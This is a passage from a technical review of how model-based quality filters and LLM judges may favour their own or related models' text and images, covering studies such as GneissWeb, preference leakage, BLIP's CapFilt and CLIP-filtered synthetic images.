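So 95% of the good examples are machine-written, while all of the bad ones come from the web. A classifier could separate the two groups fairly well just by detecting Mixtral's style. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, make the mechanism precise. A perfect classifier of this kind ranks every document x by the ratio

r(x) = p_good(x) ÷ p_web(x)

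where p_good(x) is the document's probability among the good examples and p_web(x) is its probability among the web pages. Suppose a stock phrase occurs in 10% of Mixtral's documents and 0.5% of web pages (both figures are invented). If this phrase were the only clue, its presence would give a page a ratio of about 19, whatever the page was about. Both of GneissWeb's classifiers use fastText, a simple method that works from words and short phrases, so they can pick up cues like this directly.

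It is hard to tell how much this matters in GneissWeb. Models trained on it beat models trained on FineWeb by 2.73 points across 11 benchmarks, but that gain comes from the whole recipe, which also removes duplicated passages and hard-to-read pages. The recipe keeps about two thirds of the tokens, and with a filter that lenient, a bonus of 0.3 standard deviations would raise a generator's share of the kept text only from 50% to 54%. The bonus for text that sounds like Mixtral could be much larger, though.

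Evidence from Nait Saada and colleagues suggests that such filters don't simply collect text that resembles their good examples. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several different sets of good examples. Stricter filtering mostly improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but did not reliably make the models better at predicting the good examples themselves. When the good examples came from OpenOrca, a collection of answers by GPT models, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted OpenOrca worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text did. A training set full of GPT-like text should have improved those predictions.

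They explain this with the ratio above. A page can score highly because it is unlike the rest of the web, even if it isn't much like the good examples, so the filter works mainly by removing bad pages. This makes wholesale imitation of GPT text unlikely, but the filter could still favor certain machine-like phrases, since these also set a page apart from the rest of the web.

The examples of good text used to train a filter don't have to be good training data themselves. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores over 12 benchmarks. The model trained on Cosmopedia, the source of GneissWeb's Mixtral documents, scored 10.33, compared with 11.82 for web pages with an educational score of 4 or 5 and 13.77 for DCLM. IBM's classifier therefore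 learned quality mostly from text that would be a poor choice as training data. The recipe that included it still improved on FineWeb, so an operator can't infer from a filter's success that its examples represent quality.

A filter can also raise a model's benchmark scores by letting more of the test questions into the training data, which makes those gains weaker evidence that the filter selects good text. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), who trained French and English models in the *GAPERON* project, found that neural quality filters tend to give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web.

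### Wikipedia style or machine authorship?

A direct way to test a quality classifier for bias is to change how a page is written and see whether its score changes. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three classifiers then scored both versions. One was FineWeb-Edu's, and the other two were Nvidia's NemoCurator classifiers, trained on scores from Mixtral and Nvidia's Nemotron. The last column shows how many documents moved from a score of 2 or lower to at least 3, the usual threshold.

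| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | about 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | about 5% |

A rise of 0.3 points matters because FineWeb-Edu kept only about 9% of its tokens, so an extra 6% of documents is a lot. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas the two researchers examined, from science to books and literature.

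Qwen wrote all the rewritten versions, so the experiment can't establish whether their higher scores came from being machine-written. The classifiers may score encyclopaedic prose higher, or machine-written prose of any kind. The rewritten pages may also have been better, since a model that tidies up a web page is likely to drop menus and advertisements even if nobody asks it to. Dropping them would help particularly here, because the classifiers are built on a model that reads at most 512 tokens, and more of the page's content would fit within that limit.

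Two more sets of rewrites would distinguish between the explanations. Qwen could turn the same pages into chatty forum posts, and people could turn them into Wikipedia articles. If the forum posts also scored higher than the originals, the classifiers would be responding to machine authorship or to the tidying. If scores rose as much for the human-written articles as for Qwen's, machine authorship would explain little of the increase.

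None of the three classifiers learned from Qwen's scores, so self-preference and same-family preference are unlikely explanations. If authorship plays a part, it must be through a shared preference for model-written text.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the problem starts with the judge that supplied the training scores. Three master's students rated each of 100 documents with FineWeb-Edu's rubric, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The researchers conclude that much of the classifiers' trouble comes from Llama's labels. That may be right, but the sample exaggerates the gap. The researchers balanced the documents across Llama's possible scores, although most web pages score low, so the sample contains unusually many high scores. Some of those are high by chance, and people would rate those pages lower even if Llama were unbiased. Scores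 that are too high by the same amount for every page also do no harm, because the operator can raise the threshold. It would be more useful to know whether people, too, rate the rewritten version of a page 0.3 points higher than the original.

### When one model writes and checks

Developers of synthetic data often have the same model write examples and then verify them. This is the most direct way for self-preference to affect training data, because the model judges only its own text.

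Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested such a pipeline. They wanted to train judges that aren't swayed by superficial features such as a confident tone or attractive formatting. They took questions with a known better and worse answer and had GPT-4o write more bad answers, each with subtle errors and one of these features. GPT-4o then checked whether the original good answer was still better, and removed the 11.9% of examples where it wasn't. For the message "I want to argue with you", for instance, GPT-4o was supposed to write a flawed answer with appealing formatting but wrote a useful guide to debating instead, so the check removed it.

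To test whether GPT-4o judged its own output too leniently, Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model from another family. The two verifiers agreed on 83.7% of the examples. They conclude that using one model to both generate and verify examples has a limited effect in practice.

The agreement rate doesn't support this conclusion. GPT-4o accepted 88.1% of the examples, so a second verifier that accepted everything would have agreed with it more often than Qwen3 did. If Qwen3 accepted about as many examples as GPT-4o, the two would have agreed on 79% by chance alone. The serious disagreements are those where GPT-4o accepted an example that Qwen3 rejected. The verifiers differed on 16.3% of the examples and GPT-4o rejected only 11.9%, so these serious disagreements make up at least 4.4% of all examples, and possibly as many as 16.3%.

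Even a full breakdown would be hard to interpret, because bias could make GPT-4o discard too many examples or keep too many. If it overrates its own prose, it will wrongly rate its flawed answer above the good one and discard a useful example. If it tends to judge that it followed its instructions, it will keep examples where the answer lacks the intended flaw. The two errors could partly cancel out in the total.

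Human checks are more reassuring. Two doctoral students examined 100 of the examples that had passed GPT-4o's check and found that the good answer was still better in 96. If those 100 are treated as a simple random sample, between about 2% and 10% of the kept examples are wrong. The students did not look at discarded examples, so their check does not show how many good ones GPT-4o rejected. The team built its test set in a similar way, using one Gemini model to write and a stronger one to check. The good answer was still better in 97 of 100 kept examples from that set. The stronger model was hardly lenient towards the other Gemini model's writing, rejecting between 21% and 42% of the rewritten examples, depending on the type of bias.

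These pipelines are a fairly easy case for a model checking its own work, because GPT-4o put the errors in on purpose and so could recognise them. A model that makes a mistake while trying to solve a problem correctly may well repeat it when checking. The high rate at which strong models accept their own wrong mathematics answers is a better guide to that situation than the 96% here.

Zhou and colleagues showed that checking training examples helps, since a judge trained on unchecked examples did worse on most benchmarks. But they did not train a judge on the examples that Qwen3 would have kept, so their comparison of verifiers doesn't show whether the choice of verifier affects the trained judge.

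### The filter's judge can't grade the result

Suppose the team trains its small assistant on the data that A selected and wants to know whether the filter helped. The easiest way to check is to have A compare the new assistant with an older one. But the new assistant has learned from data that A favored, so A may favor its answers for the same reasons.

Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a student model because the student was trained on data that the judge or a related model produced. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and studied this problem in *Preference Leakage*. A check for self-preference in the narrow sense would miss it because the judge didn't write the answers it is grading.

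In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team then trained student copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, each on one generator's answers. They started from versions without chat training so that the students would not already have learned from another model's answers. The generators then acted as judges, comparing the students' answers with one another on two benchmarks.

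For each student, let a be its win rate according to its own teacher and b its win rate according to the other judge. The student's leakage is

(a − b) ÷ (a + b)

and the preference leakage score is the average over the two students in a pair. If the students are evenly matched and each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, the score is 20%. For unevenly matched students, the same gap in win rates produces a higher score. The table averages the two benchmarks.

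| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All of the large scores involve Gemini. The score measures only how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students, without comparing either judge to human ratings. The smaller score for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that both rate each other's students fairly, or that each favours the other's students as much as its own. In the pairs with Gemini, it's impossible to tell which judge is biased, or whether the two use different criteria.

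A smaller test by the same team did use human labels. In each pair of answers, one came from a "student" model trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and GPT-4 chose which was better. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points. Because these students are weak models, random errors in the human labels would tend to push this difference below zero, so the positive result is fairly convincing.

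Leakage also shrank when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. The students were Mistral models, and the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with different judges from the same two series, such as GPT-4-turbo, and to 2.8% with judges from the same companies' older series. Mixing in other training data reduced the score roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

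The judges could not identify which answers came from their own students, so recognition doesn't explain the result. But a small trained classifier identified the right student among three in 82.4% of cases, so each student's writing carried clear traces of its teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. As in the earlier rewriting experiments, it's hard to say which feature of the wording mattered.

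In most of these experiments, a model related to the judge wrote the training data, whereas a filter only selects it. In a variation closer to filtering, GPT-4o and Gemini picked the better of two sampled answers to each prompt, and the students learned from these choices through direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The leakage score averaged 5.2%, with 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other. Selection alone may therefore pass on some of a judge's preferences, though far less than writing the data does. Li and colleagues ran this variation on only one pair of students, and a score this small could be due to chance.

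*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect in a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios, each with a student's response and the coach's feedback. The team trained two small models, one from IBM's Granite line and one from Alibaba's Qwen line, on three different amounts of this material. Five judges then scored the models' feedback on 200 held-out scenarios. Two of the judges were related to the small models, and a third, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was related to the model that wrote the data. None of the three met the team's criterion for favouring related models.

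This is weak evidence against preference leakage. Both small models learned from Claude at every training size, so Claude never scored a student of another teacher. The team could only check whether Claude's scores rose relative to another judge's as the amount of Claude data grew, and it counted a rise only if it appeared in both models. If 900 examples were already enough to make a model sound like Claude, further examples would have changed little. For correctness and completeness, all five judges compared the feedback with a reference answer that Claude had written, so even the unrelated judges were rewarding agreement with Claude. Many scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room for favouritism to raise them.

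The average scores show no clear pattern either. For the Granite model with the most training, Claude gave 0.88 for correctness, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.73, and Google's Gemma, which has no connection to the data or the students, gave 0.93. Claude gave lower scores than GPT-6.1 Sol on whether the feedback stuck to the facts of the scenario. The study had no expert ratings and trained each model only once, so it can neither confirm nor rule out a moderate bias.

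Li and colleagues provide enough reason not to use a filter's judge, or a closely related model, to evaluate the filter. The concern applies to careful projects too. Godey and colleagues filtered web text with a classifier trained on 500,000 quality labels from Llama 3.1 70B. The resulting models did poorly on benchmarks but scored higher than comparable models when a language model judged their text completions. That result is reassuring only if the judge's preferences are independent of those of the Llama model that supplied the labels.

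### Could the favoured text be better for training?

Extra model-written text in the kept data, treated so far as a drawback, may be a benefit. Niklaus and colleagues had a small Gemma model rewrite web pages in Wikipedia style, which is almost the same operation that inflated scores in the study of quality classifiers. A model trained on an equal mixture of these rewrites and high-scoring web pages averaged 13.14 over the 12 benchmarks, compared with 11.82 for one trained on the high-scoring pages alone. Rewriting pages as mathematics problems, tables or tutorials led to higher scores, between 14.30 and 15.31.

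Those rewrites started from good pages. Rewriting also helped with poor pages, where there is more reason to worry that a filter will admit a page because a model has polished it. When the team rewrote pages with educational scores of 0 or 1 as tutorials and mixed them with high-scoring pages, the trained model reached 12.99. That is better than using twice as many high-scoring pages, and much better than the 8.83 from the poor pages in their original form. A higher classifier score for a rewritten page may therefore be justified.

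The benefit has limits. Training only on tutorials gave a score of 12.32, two points less than the mixture with web pages, and models trained on rewritten text did worse on two tests of everyday reasoning. The choice of rewriting model also mattered. Averaged over four formats, training on text by SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, gave a score of 16.55, compared with 14.49 for text by Qwen3. Qwen3 had followed its instructions more faithfully. In a sample of mathematics problems, all of its outputs had a complete problem and solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's. But Qwen3's texts were repetitive, and in a larger sample about three quarters of them opened with the same word. SmolLM2 had also trained specifically on rewriting tasks, so repetition may not fully explain the difference. A judge that scores one text at a time would probably score Qwen3's complete solutions higher, and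 it can't detect that thousands of texts begin alike. A filter that favours one generator can make the data more uniform in this way.

A separate argument is that self-preference, though it makes a model a poor evaluator, could help it filter training data for a closely related student model. Fine-tuning changes a model most where it predicted the next token badly. If an answer is correct but its wording is unfamiliar, part of the training goes into learning the wording, which may disturb things the model already does well. More of the change can go into the content when the wording is familiar. Judges may favour text to which they assign high probability, so a judge that is the student's base model or a close relative could select text that suits the student.

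The argument only works if the judge and the student are related, since text that is familiar to a Llama judge may be strange to a Qwen student. It also has a limit, because a student learns nothing from text it already predicts perfectly. The results on rewritten web pages don't directly support the argument, because Niklaus and colleagues trained their models from scratch. No text is familiar to a model with random weights, so the gains must have some other cause. A proper test would start from a trained model, collect several answers to each question, and keep only those that a program confirms are correct. It would then fine-tune one copy of the model on the answers the model finds most likely and another on those it finds least likely. Without the check for correctness, the test would confuse familiarity with quality, because a good model's most likely answers are also more often right.

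Nait Saada and colleagues tested ease of learning another way. If clean text is easier to learn from, a model trained on it should predict even messy text better than a model trained on messy text does. They found this with mixtures of clean and messy documents they had assembled, but not with the subsets that quality classifiers select. They concluded that these classifiers capture something closer to style or subject matter. So text with a high score isn't generally easier to learn from, although this doesn't settle what happens when the judge and the student are the same model.

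### From a biased judge to a worse model

The argument against filtering with a biased judge has several steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones. Controlled studies have shown that some judges overrate their own text. If the bias found in pairwise tests also appears in the scores the filter uses, a strict cutoff will give this text a larger share of the kept data. Experiments on web text have shown that rewriting a page can raise its score above the threshold, but the role of machine authorship in this is inferred. The claim that a larger share of such text makes the trained model worse is also an inference, and it does not always hold, since training on rewritten web pages has improved some models.

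A team could test the last step by training two copies of one model on equal amounts of data from the same pool. It would filter the data for the first copy using the judge's raw scores, and for the second using those scores minus the judge's measured bonus for its own text. People or a program would have to grade the results, since the judge and related models could prefer the first copy because of the same bias. The difference may well be small, since the bonus lowered average quality by no more than 0.03 standard deviations in the calculation above. The team would also need more than one run of each copy, because Niklaus and colleagues found that their benchmark averages varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points between training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

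## Captioning and filtering image-text data with models

In 2022, a year before the first reports of self-preference in language model judges, researchers at Salesforce ran a similar experiment with images. They varied how much a caption filter had in common with the model that wrote the captions, then trained new models on the captions that passed.

### BLIP's captioner and filter

Images on the web usually come with text, but it often doesn't describe the picture. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes a picture whose web text is "from bridge near my house". The paper's model captioned it "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset".

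CapFilt starts with a vision-language model trained on 14 million images with their existing text. It fine-tunes two copies of this model separately on COCO, a smaller collection of images with human-written captions. One copy, the captioner, writes a new caption for each web image. The other, the filter, predicts whether a text matches an image and removes mismatches from both the web text and the new captions. A new model then trains on the remaining pairs and the human-captioned images. This is an early form of *recaptioning*, replacing or supplementing an image's web text with a caption written by a model.

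The two copies normally have separate parameters (the numbers a model learns), so they diverge during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also tried sharing all parameters between the captioner and the filter except those in the self-attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. The table compares both versions with a model trained on the original text alone.

| Measure | Original text only | Shared parameters | Separate parameters |
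|---|---|---|---|
| Captions rejected by the filter | – | 8% | 25% |
| COCO: finding the text for an image | 78.4 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| COCO: finding the image for a text | 60.7 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| Flickr30k: finding the text for an image | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| Flickr30k: finding the image for a text | 82.1 | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| COCO captions, BLEU-4 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 38.6 |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 127.8 | 129.0 | 129.7 |
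| nocaps captions, CIDEr | 102.2 | 103.5 | 105.1 |
| nocaps captions, SPICE | 13.9 | 14.2 | 14.4 |

The retrieval scores are the percentage of searches in which the right item came first. BLEU-4, CIDEr and SPICE measure how closely a model's captions resemble human ones.

Sharing parameters between the captioner and the filter cut the rejection rate from 25% to 8% and lowered all eight scores by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The shared version still scored higher than the original text on every measure, with 44% to 67% of the improvement that separate parameters gave. Captioning and filtering can therefore be better than doing neither, even when the filter is too similar to the captioner.

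Li and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to "confirmation bias", meaning that the shared filter was less likely to catch the captioner's mistakes. This explanation is plausible and fits Philautia-Eval's later finding that all 12 vision-language models tested favoured their own captions.

Sharing parameters changed both the rejection rate and the results, but the experiment doesn't establish why. The rejection rate measures how many captions the filter rejected, and nobody checked how many were wrong. The shared filter may have accepted too many of the shared captioner's mistakes in particular, or been worse at detecting mistakes in general. The shared captioner may also have produced different captions, because fine-tuning one set of parameters for both captioning and filtering changes how the model does each.

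Another experiment in the same paper shows that the captions alone can produce this pattern. The team normally drew each word of a caption at random from the more likely options. When they switched to beam search, which looks for the most probable caption, the filter rejected 19% of captions instead of 25%. The trained model's scores all fell to within 0.6 points of the shared version's. The filter was the same kind as before, so leniency can't be the reason. Li and colleagues suggest that beam search produces safe captions from which the next model learns less. Sharing parameters could have made the captions safer too.

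The team could have separated these explanations by having each filter check the other version's captions and having people label a sample. If the shared filter passed more wrong captions from the shared captioner than from the separate one, and the separate filter did not, that would be good evidence for self-preference bias. A filter unrelated to either captioner would also help, because even the separate filter and captioner began as copies of one model and learned from the same human captions. The experiment therefore only compares a very closely related pair with a slightly less related one.

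### Why CLIP score may favour synthetic images

Many developers filter image-text pairs by CLIP score, for example by keeping only the top 30%. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) reports that common filters discard between 60% and 90% of the original web data. When a filter discards this much, even a small bonus in score for one kind of image can noticeably change the mix of images that remain, as it did in the calculation for text.

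In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic images had higher average CLIP scores than real ones after filtering, even though they were worse for training. For five image classification tasks, they generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and retrieved real ones from LAION-2B, the web collection that Stable Diffusion was trained on. They used CLIP to compare each image with phrases such as "a photo of a flute" and kept the top 30% of each class, filtering the synthetic and real images separately.

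The researchers then fine-tuned an image model on each set. At equal sizes, training on synthetic images never worked better than training on real ones. On a test of recognising aircraft types, the model's accuracy was 64.9% without fine-tuning, 68.7% after training on 139,000 synthetic images and 82.7% after training on the same number of real ones. It took 500,000 synthetic images to match 15,000 real ones.

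Three synthetic images of flutes scored 0.285, 0.265 and 0.263, although Geng and colleagues call them obviously wrong to the human eye. Only the top 30% of retrieved real flute images scored 0.249 or higher. Filtering the real and synthetic images together at that threshold would have kept all three synthetic images and removed 70% of the real ones.

A high CLIP score for a synthetic image isn't always a mistake. The score measures how well an image matches a text, and a generated image of a flute may match "a photo of a flute" better than a web photo that also shows the musician, the room and a music stand. But an image that matches its label well can still be of little use for training. The synthetic images of the Airbus A320 were recognisable as aeroplanes but often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels, which matters when the task is to tell aircraft types apart. Geng and colleagues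 report no human ratings of how well the images matched their labels, so the evidence that CLIP overrated some of them consists of three flute images chosen as an illustration.

*Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) describes a more direct test, using real and generated images with similar content. Models ranked the images by relevance to a text query, as CLIP can do for search. They tended to rank the generated images higher, even though these were no more relevant. This happened across models with different architectures and training data, and adding generated images to the training data made it worse.

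One possible cause is that the generator and the filter share components. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with the text encoder of a CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and Nguyen and colleagues used the same CLIP model as their filter. If CLIP represents the names of two aircraft almost identically, Stable Diffusion has little information for drawing them differently, and the filter would also have trouble detecting that the wrong aircraft had appeared.

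### A preference for typical examples

CLIP may also favour images that are typical of their class, which generators produce in large numbers. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, tested this by dividing the real images of each class into two groups. An image went into the typical group if it was the nearest neighbour of at least one other image in its class, and into the varied group otherwise. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the synthetic images with high CLIP scores were closer to the typical group. Their average similarity was 0.946 to the typical group and 0.943 to the varied group using CLIP's image features, and 0.839 and 0.805 using those of another network, ConvNeXt.

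These gaps are small, and CLIP may not have caused them. Liu and colleagues also found that generators overproduce typical images, so a random selection of synthetic images would probably show gaps in the same direction. Without the similarities for a random selection, one can't tell how much the filter added.

Their training results are stronger evidence against filtering synthetic images this way. They trained two kinds of image classifier on ImageNet with synthetic images selected either by CLIP score or at random. Selecting by CLIP score did worse than random selection in all eight comparisons, by between 1 and 9 percentage points. The largest gap came from fine-tuning a ResNet-50 classifier on a million synthetic images, where accuracy was 62.6% with CLIP selection and 71.9% with random selection.

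A shared text encoder can't explain this result, because the generator in this test, EDM2, used class labels instead of text prompts. The preference for typical images is a more plausible explanation, though Liu and colleagues didn't isolate it from the other things CLIP score measures. A classifier trained on a hundred thousand ordinary views of dogs may learn more from an unusual one, which is likely to have a lower CLIP score.

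This is not self-preference, because CLIP did not generate the images. It is closer to the preference that language models share for model-written text. Stable Diffusion is also related to CLIP, since it contains a CLIP text encoder. A filter that shares no components with the generator should avoid blind spots caused by shared components, but it could still prefer typical images.

Training on more synthetic images doesn't always do measurable harm. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) had Stable Diffusion draw new images from the captions of about 2.8 million web images, then trained models on versions of the collection with anywhere from none to all of the images replaced. The models' ability to find the right image for a text stayed about the same whatever the share of synthetic images. The generated images may have matched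 the captions better than the web images did, which would make up for some loss of realism. Finding a picture of an everyday scene also takes less visual detail than telling one aircraft from another. The small training set also made the models fairly weak, and a stronger model might have been more sensitive to the difference.

### Combining web text with model captions

Model-written captions also get higher CLIP scores than web text. For the same images, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average of 0.251 for captions by BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, and 0.208 for the original web text. Much of this difference probably arises because the captions describe the images better, since web text such as "Image Not Found" describes nothing. Replacing the web text of a fixed set of images with BLIP-2 captions raised the retrieval scores of models trained on that set by more than half.

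The team worked with 128 million image-text pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filters. One of their recipes kept the web text for the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. It replaced the web text of the other images with BLIP-2 captions and kept only the new pairs that reached the same CLIP threshold. Mixtures of this kind beat the best filter for web text alone by 2 points on ImageNet and by 4 points on average over 38 tasks.

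This recipe limits the damage from a preference for model captions. It keeps web text that passes the threshold, even if BLIP-2's caption for that image would have scored higher, so the preference can only affect how many model captions are added. A filter that kept only the higher-scoring caption for each image would replace much more of the human writing, including some good examples.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that model-generated captions still need filtering. This holds for their overall results, but in retrieval the unfiltered captions did best. The table shows retrieval scores averaged over finding images from texts and finding texts from images.

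| Captions in the training data | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| All web text | 13.2 |
| Web text, top 30% | 19.7 |
| Web text, top 30%, plus filtered BLIP-2 captions for the rest | 38.0 |
| Web text, top 30%, plus all BLIP-2 captions for the rest | 40.5 |
| BLIP-2 captions, top 50% | 40.1 |
| All BLIP-2 captions | 41.7 |

These scores probably overstate the value of the model captions. The retrieval tests come from COCO and Flickr30k, whose captions are plain descriptions much like BLIP-2's, and BLIP-2 had been trained on COCO. A model trained on BLIP-2 captions would have an advantage on such tests even if it learned no more about images from them than from other captions.

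CLIP score also did not consistently identify the best captioning model. Nguyen and colleagues compared five captioners, and a version of CoCa had the highest average CLIP similarity (0.260). Training on its captions gave the best accuracy on ImageNet (32.1%) but the worst retrieval score on Flickr30k (39.5%). The captioner with the best retrieval score (54.9%) had a CLIP similarity of only 0.235.

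Model captions improved ImageNet accuracy less as the data grew. Adding filtered BLIP-2 captions to the best selection of web text raised accuracy by 2.5 points with a pool of 400 million pairs, but by only 1.2 points with 1.28 billion. The captions contained fewer distinct three-word sequences than web text, and this gap widened in larger samples. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety limits the captions' benefit at scale, although image quality may also matter more in a large pool.

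*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for video. Captions from a model trained on Facebook and Instagram videos led to much better retrieval than users' own captions, but lower classification accuracy. The developers suspected that the cause was repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the captions, and had a small Llama model rewrite them. Rewriting can remove the repetition, but it also adds a second model's own patterns.

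### How developers recaption images now

Recaptioning is common in current projects, usually together with several filters. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an image generator whose developers recaptioned images on a large scale in Chinese and English. They removed uninformative or badly mismatched captions with simple rules, small models and checks that the text agrees with the image. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes combining a CLIP filter for the original pairs with additional model-written captions, which is closer to the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues.

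Some developers remove synthetic images from their data but add synthetic captions. The data for *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026) started as more than 10 billion image-text pairs from the web. The developers used a classifier to remove AI-generated images and blocked websites with a high proportion of them. A model then wrote captions of 30 to 1,000 words for the remaining images.

Vision-language models now do some of the filtering as well. In *BlendFusion* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B removes computer-rendered images that would be hard to caption reliably, such as extreme close-ups and fragments of objects. This should prevent many bad captions. However, it may also remove images that Qwen can't interpret but a person would recognise at once, and this loss can't be detected from the remaining captions.

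*Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) used models to describe images from several assigned perspectives and a small Qwen model to check the results. The Qwen model was trained on GPT-5's judgments to score whether a caption fits both the image and the perspective, so it can inherit GPT-5's preferences along with its standards, as the web-text classifiers could inherit Llama's. If a GPT model also wrote some of the captions, the filter could unfairly favor them even though it is a Qwen model.

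Wang and colleagues trained a filter on machine-written captions in a way that makes such an advantage less likely. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote captions at four levels of quality. The best were accurate and detailed, the next had a single error, and the worst had nothing to do with the image. Because Claude wrote both good and bad captions, the filter could not tell them apart just by recognising Claude's style, as GneissWeb's classifier could with Mixtral's. They also added 4,000 human-written captions, all labelled good.

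The filter could still have learned to favour the kind of caption Claude writes when asked for a good one. The instructions for the best level specified a "comprehensive, detail-enriched" caption, so the filter may treat length or density of detail as a sign of quality. It might then score a short, correct caption written by a person lower than it deserves.

### When the filter's teacher grades the results

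Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025), in *Trust the Model*, built a small filter that developers can run cheaply on their own computers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5,000 image-caption pairs from 1 to 10 and explained each score. Half of the captions were web text and half came from a recaptioned collection. The researchers reviewed the scores by hand, then trained Qwen2-VL-2B to reproduce them.

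They applied the filter to 20,000 new pairs from the web and kept the 3,500 that scored at least 9. The average CLIP similarity was 0.313 for the kept pairs, 0.298 for the full set and 0.297 for a random sample of 3,500. They then trained one captioning model on the kept pairs and another on the full set. Gemini compared the two models' captions for 500 images with a reference caption, and chose the caption from the model trained on the kept pairs in 297 cases (59.4%).

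Neither gain is likely to be due to chance. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error on 59.4% is about 4 points. But the measures are too similar to the filter to show that it improved the data.

CLIP had no part in training this filter, so the higher similarity shows that two different models partly agree about which captions match. It doesn't show that the new filter is better than CLIP, which it is meant to replace, because choosing the same number of pairs by CLIP score would always give the highest average CLIP similarity. The reported significance test implies that the CLIP scores had a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the scores were normally distributed, keeping the 3,500 pairs with the highest scores would have raised the average to about 0.36. The new filter achieved roughly a quarter of that increase. It may have caught problems that CLIP misses, or it may be worse at finding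 good matches, and CLIP similarity can't distinguish the two.

Gemini's verdict is also circular. The filter learned from Gemini what counts as a good caption and chose the training data, and Gemini then compared the resulting models. This set-up can produce preference leakage. The reference captions limit the effect of Gemini's preferences, because its task was to pick the closer match, but those preferences can still affect the choice when both captions are partly right. Toibazar and colleagues describe the test pairs only as high-quality and previously unseen. If Gemini or the new filter had helped to select them, the references would lean towards captions Gemini prefers.

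Perplexity, the team's third measure, fell from 170.2 for the full set to 137.2 for the kept captions. They count this as an improvement because predictable text tends to be fluent, but a filter that favoured familiar wording over accuracy would also lower perplexity.

An independent test would select equally large training sets from the same pool with the new filter, with CLIP score and at random. It would then train the same model on each set several times and score it on a test that neither Gemini nor CLIP grades. Wang and colleagues came close to this with their own filter. They had each filter keep 30% of the same pool, trained the same type of model on each selection and tested it on five sets of questions about images. Their filter led to an average score of 31.3, compared with 28.7 for a strong CLIP-based filter and 30.4 for the best version of an earlier vision-language filter. Neither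 Claude nor CLIP graded the answers, so matching either model's preferences couldn't raise the scores directly.

Better scores on such a test would not rule out a bias towards model-written captions, since a biased filter can still be useful overall. Measuring the bias would require human-written and model-written captions for the same images, with people confirming which are accurate. Researchers could then insert the same mistake into both kinds, such as changing the colour of a car, and compare how often the filter accepts each. Pairs from the web alone, like the 20,000 in the test by Toibazar and colleagues, don't allow this comparison.

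## Filtering and retraining over several rounds

If a model trained on filtered data writes the next pool, the judge applies its bias to a pool that already contains more of the answers it prefers. In the single-pass calculation, judge A's bonus for its own answers raised their share of the data from 50% to 60%. Suppose the next model writes in A's style 60% of the time and A filters that model's answers in the same way. A's style then makes up 70% of the kept data after the second round and 78% after the third. The share grows even though A's bias stays the same, because each round multiplies the ratio of A-style answers to other answers by about 1.5.

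This assumes that a model reproduces the mix of styles in its training data and that no other data enters the pool. Experiments and theory show when such a loop improves a model, when it makes the model drift, and what the model drifts towards.

### Scores that rise while quality doesn't

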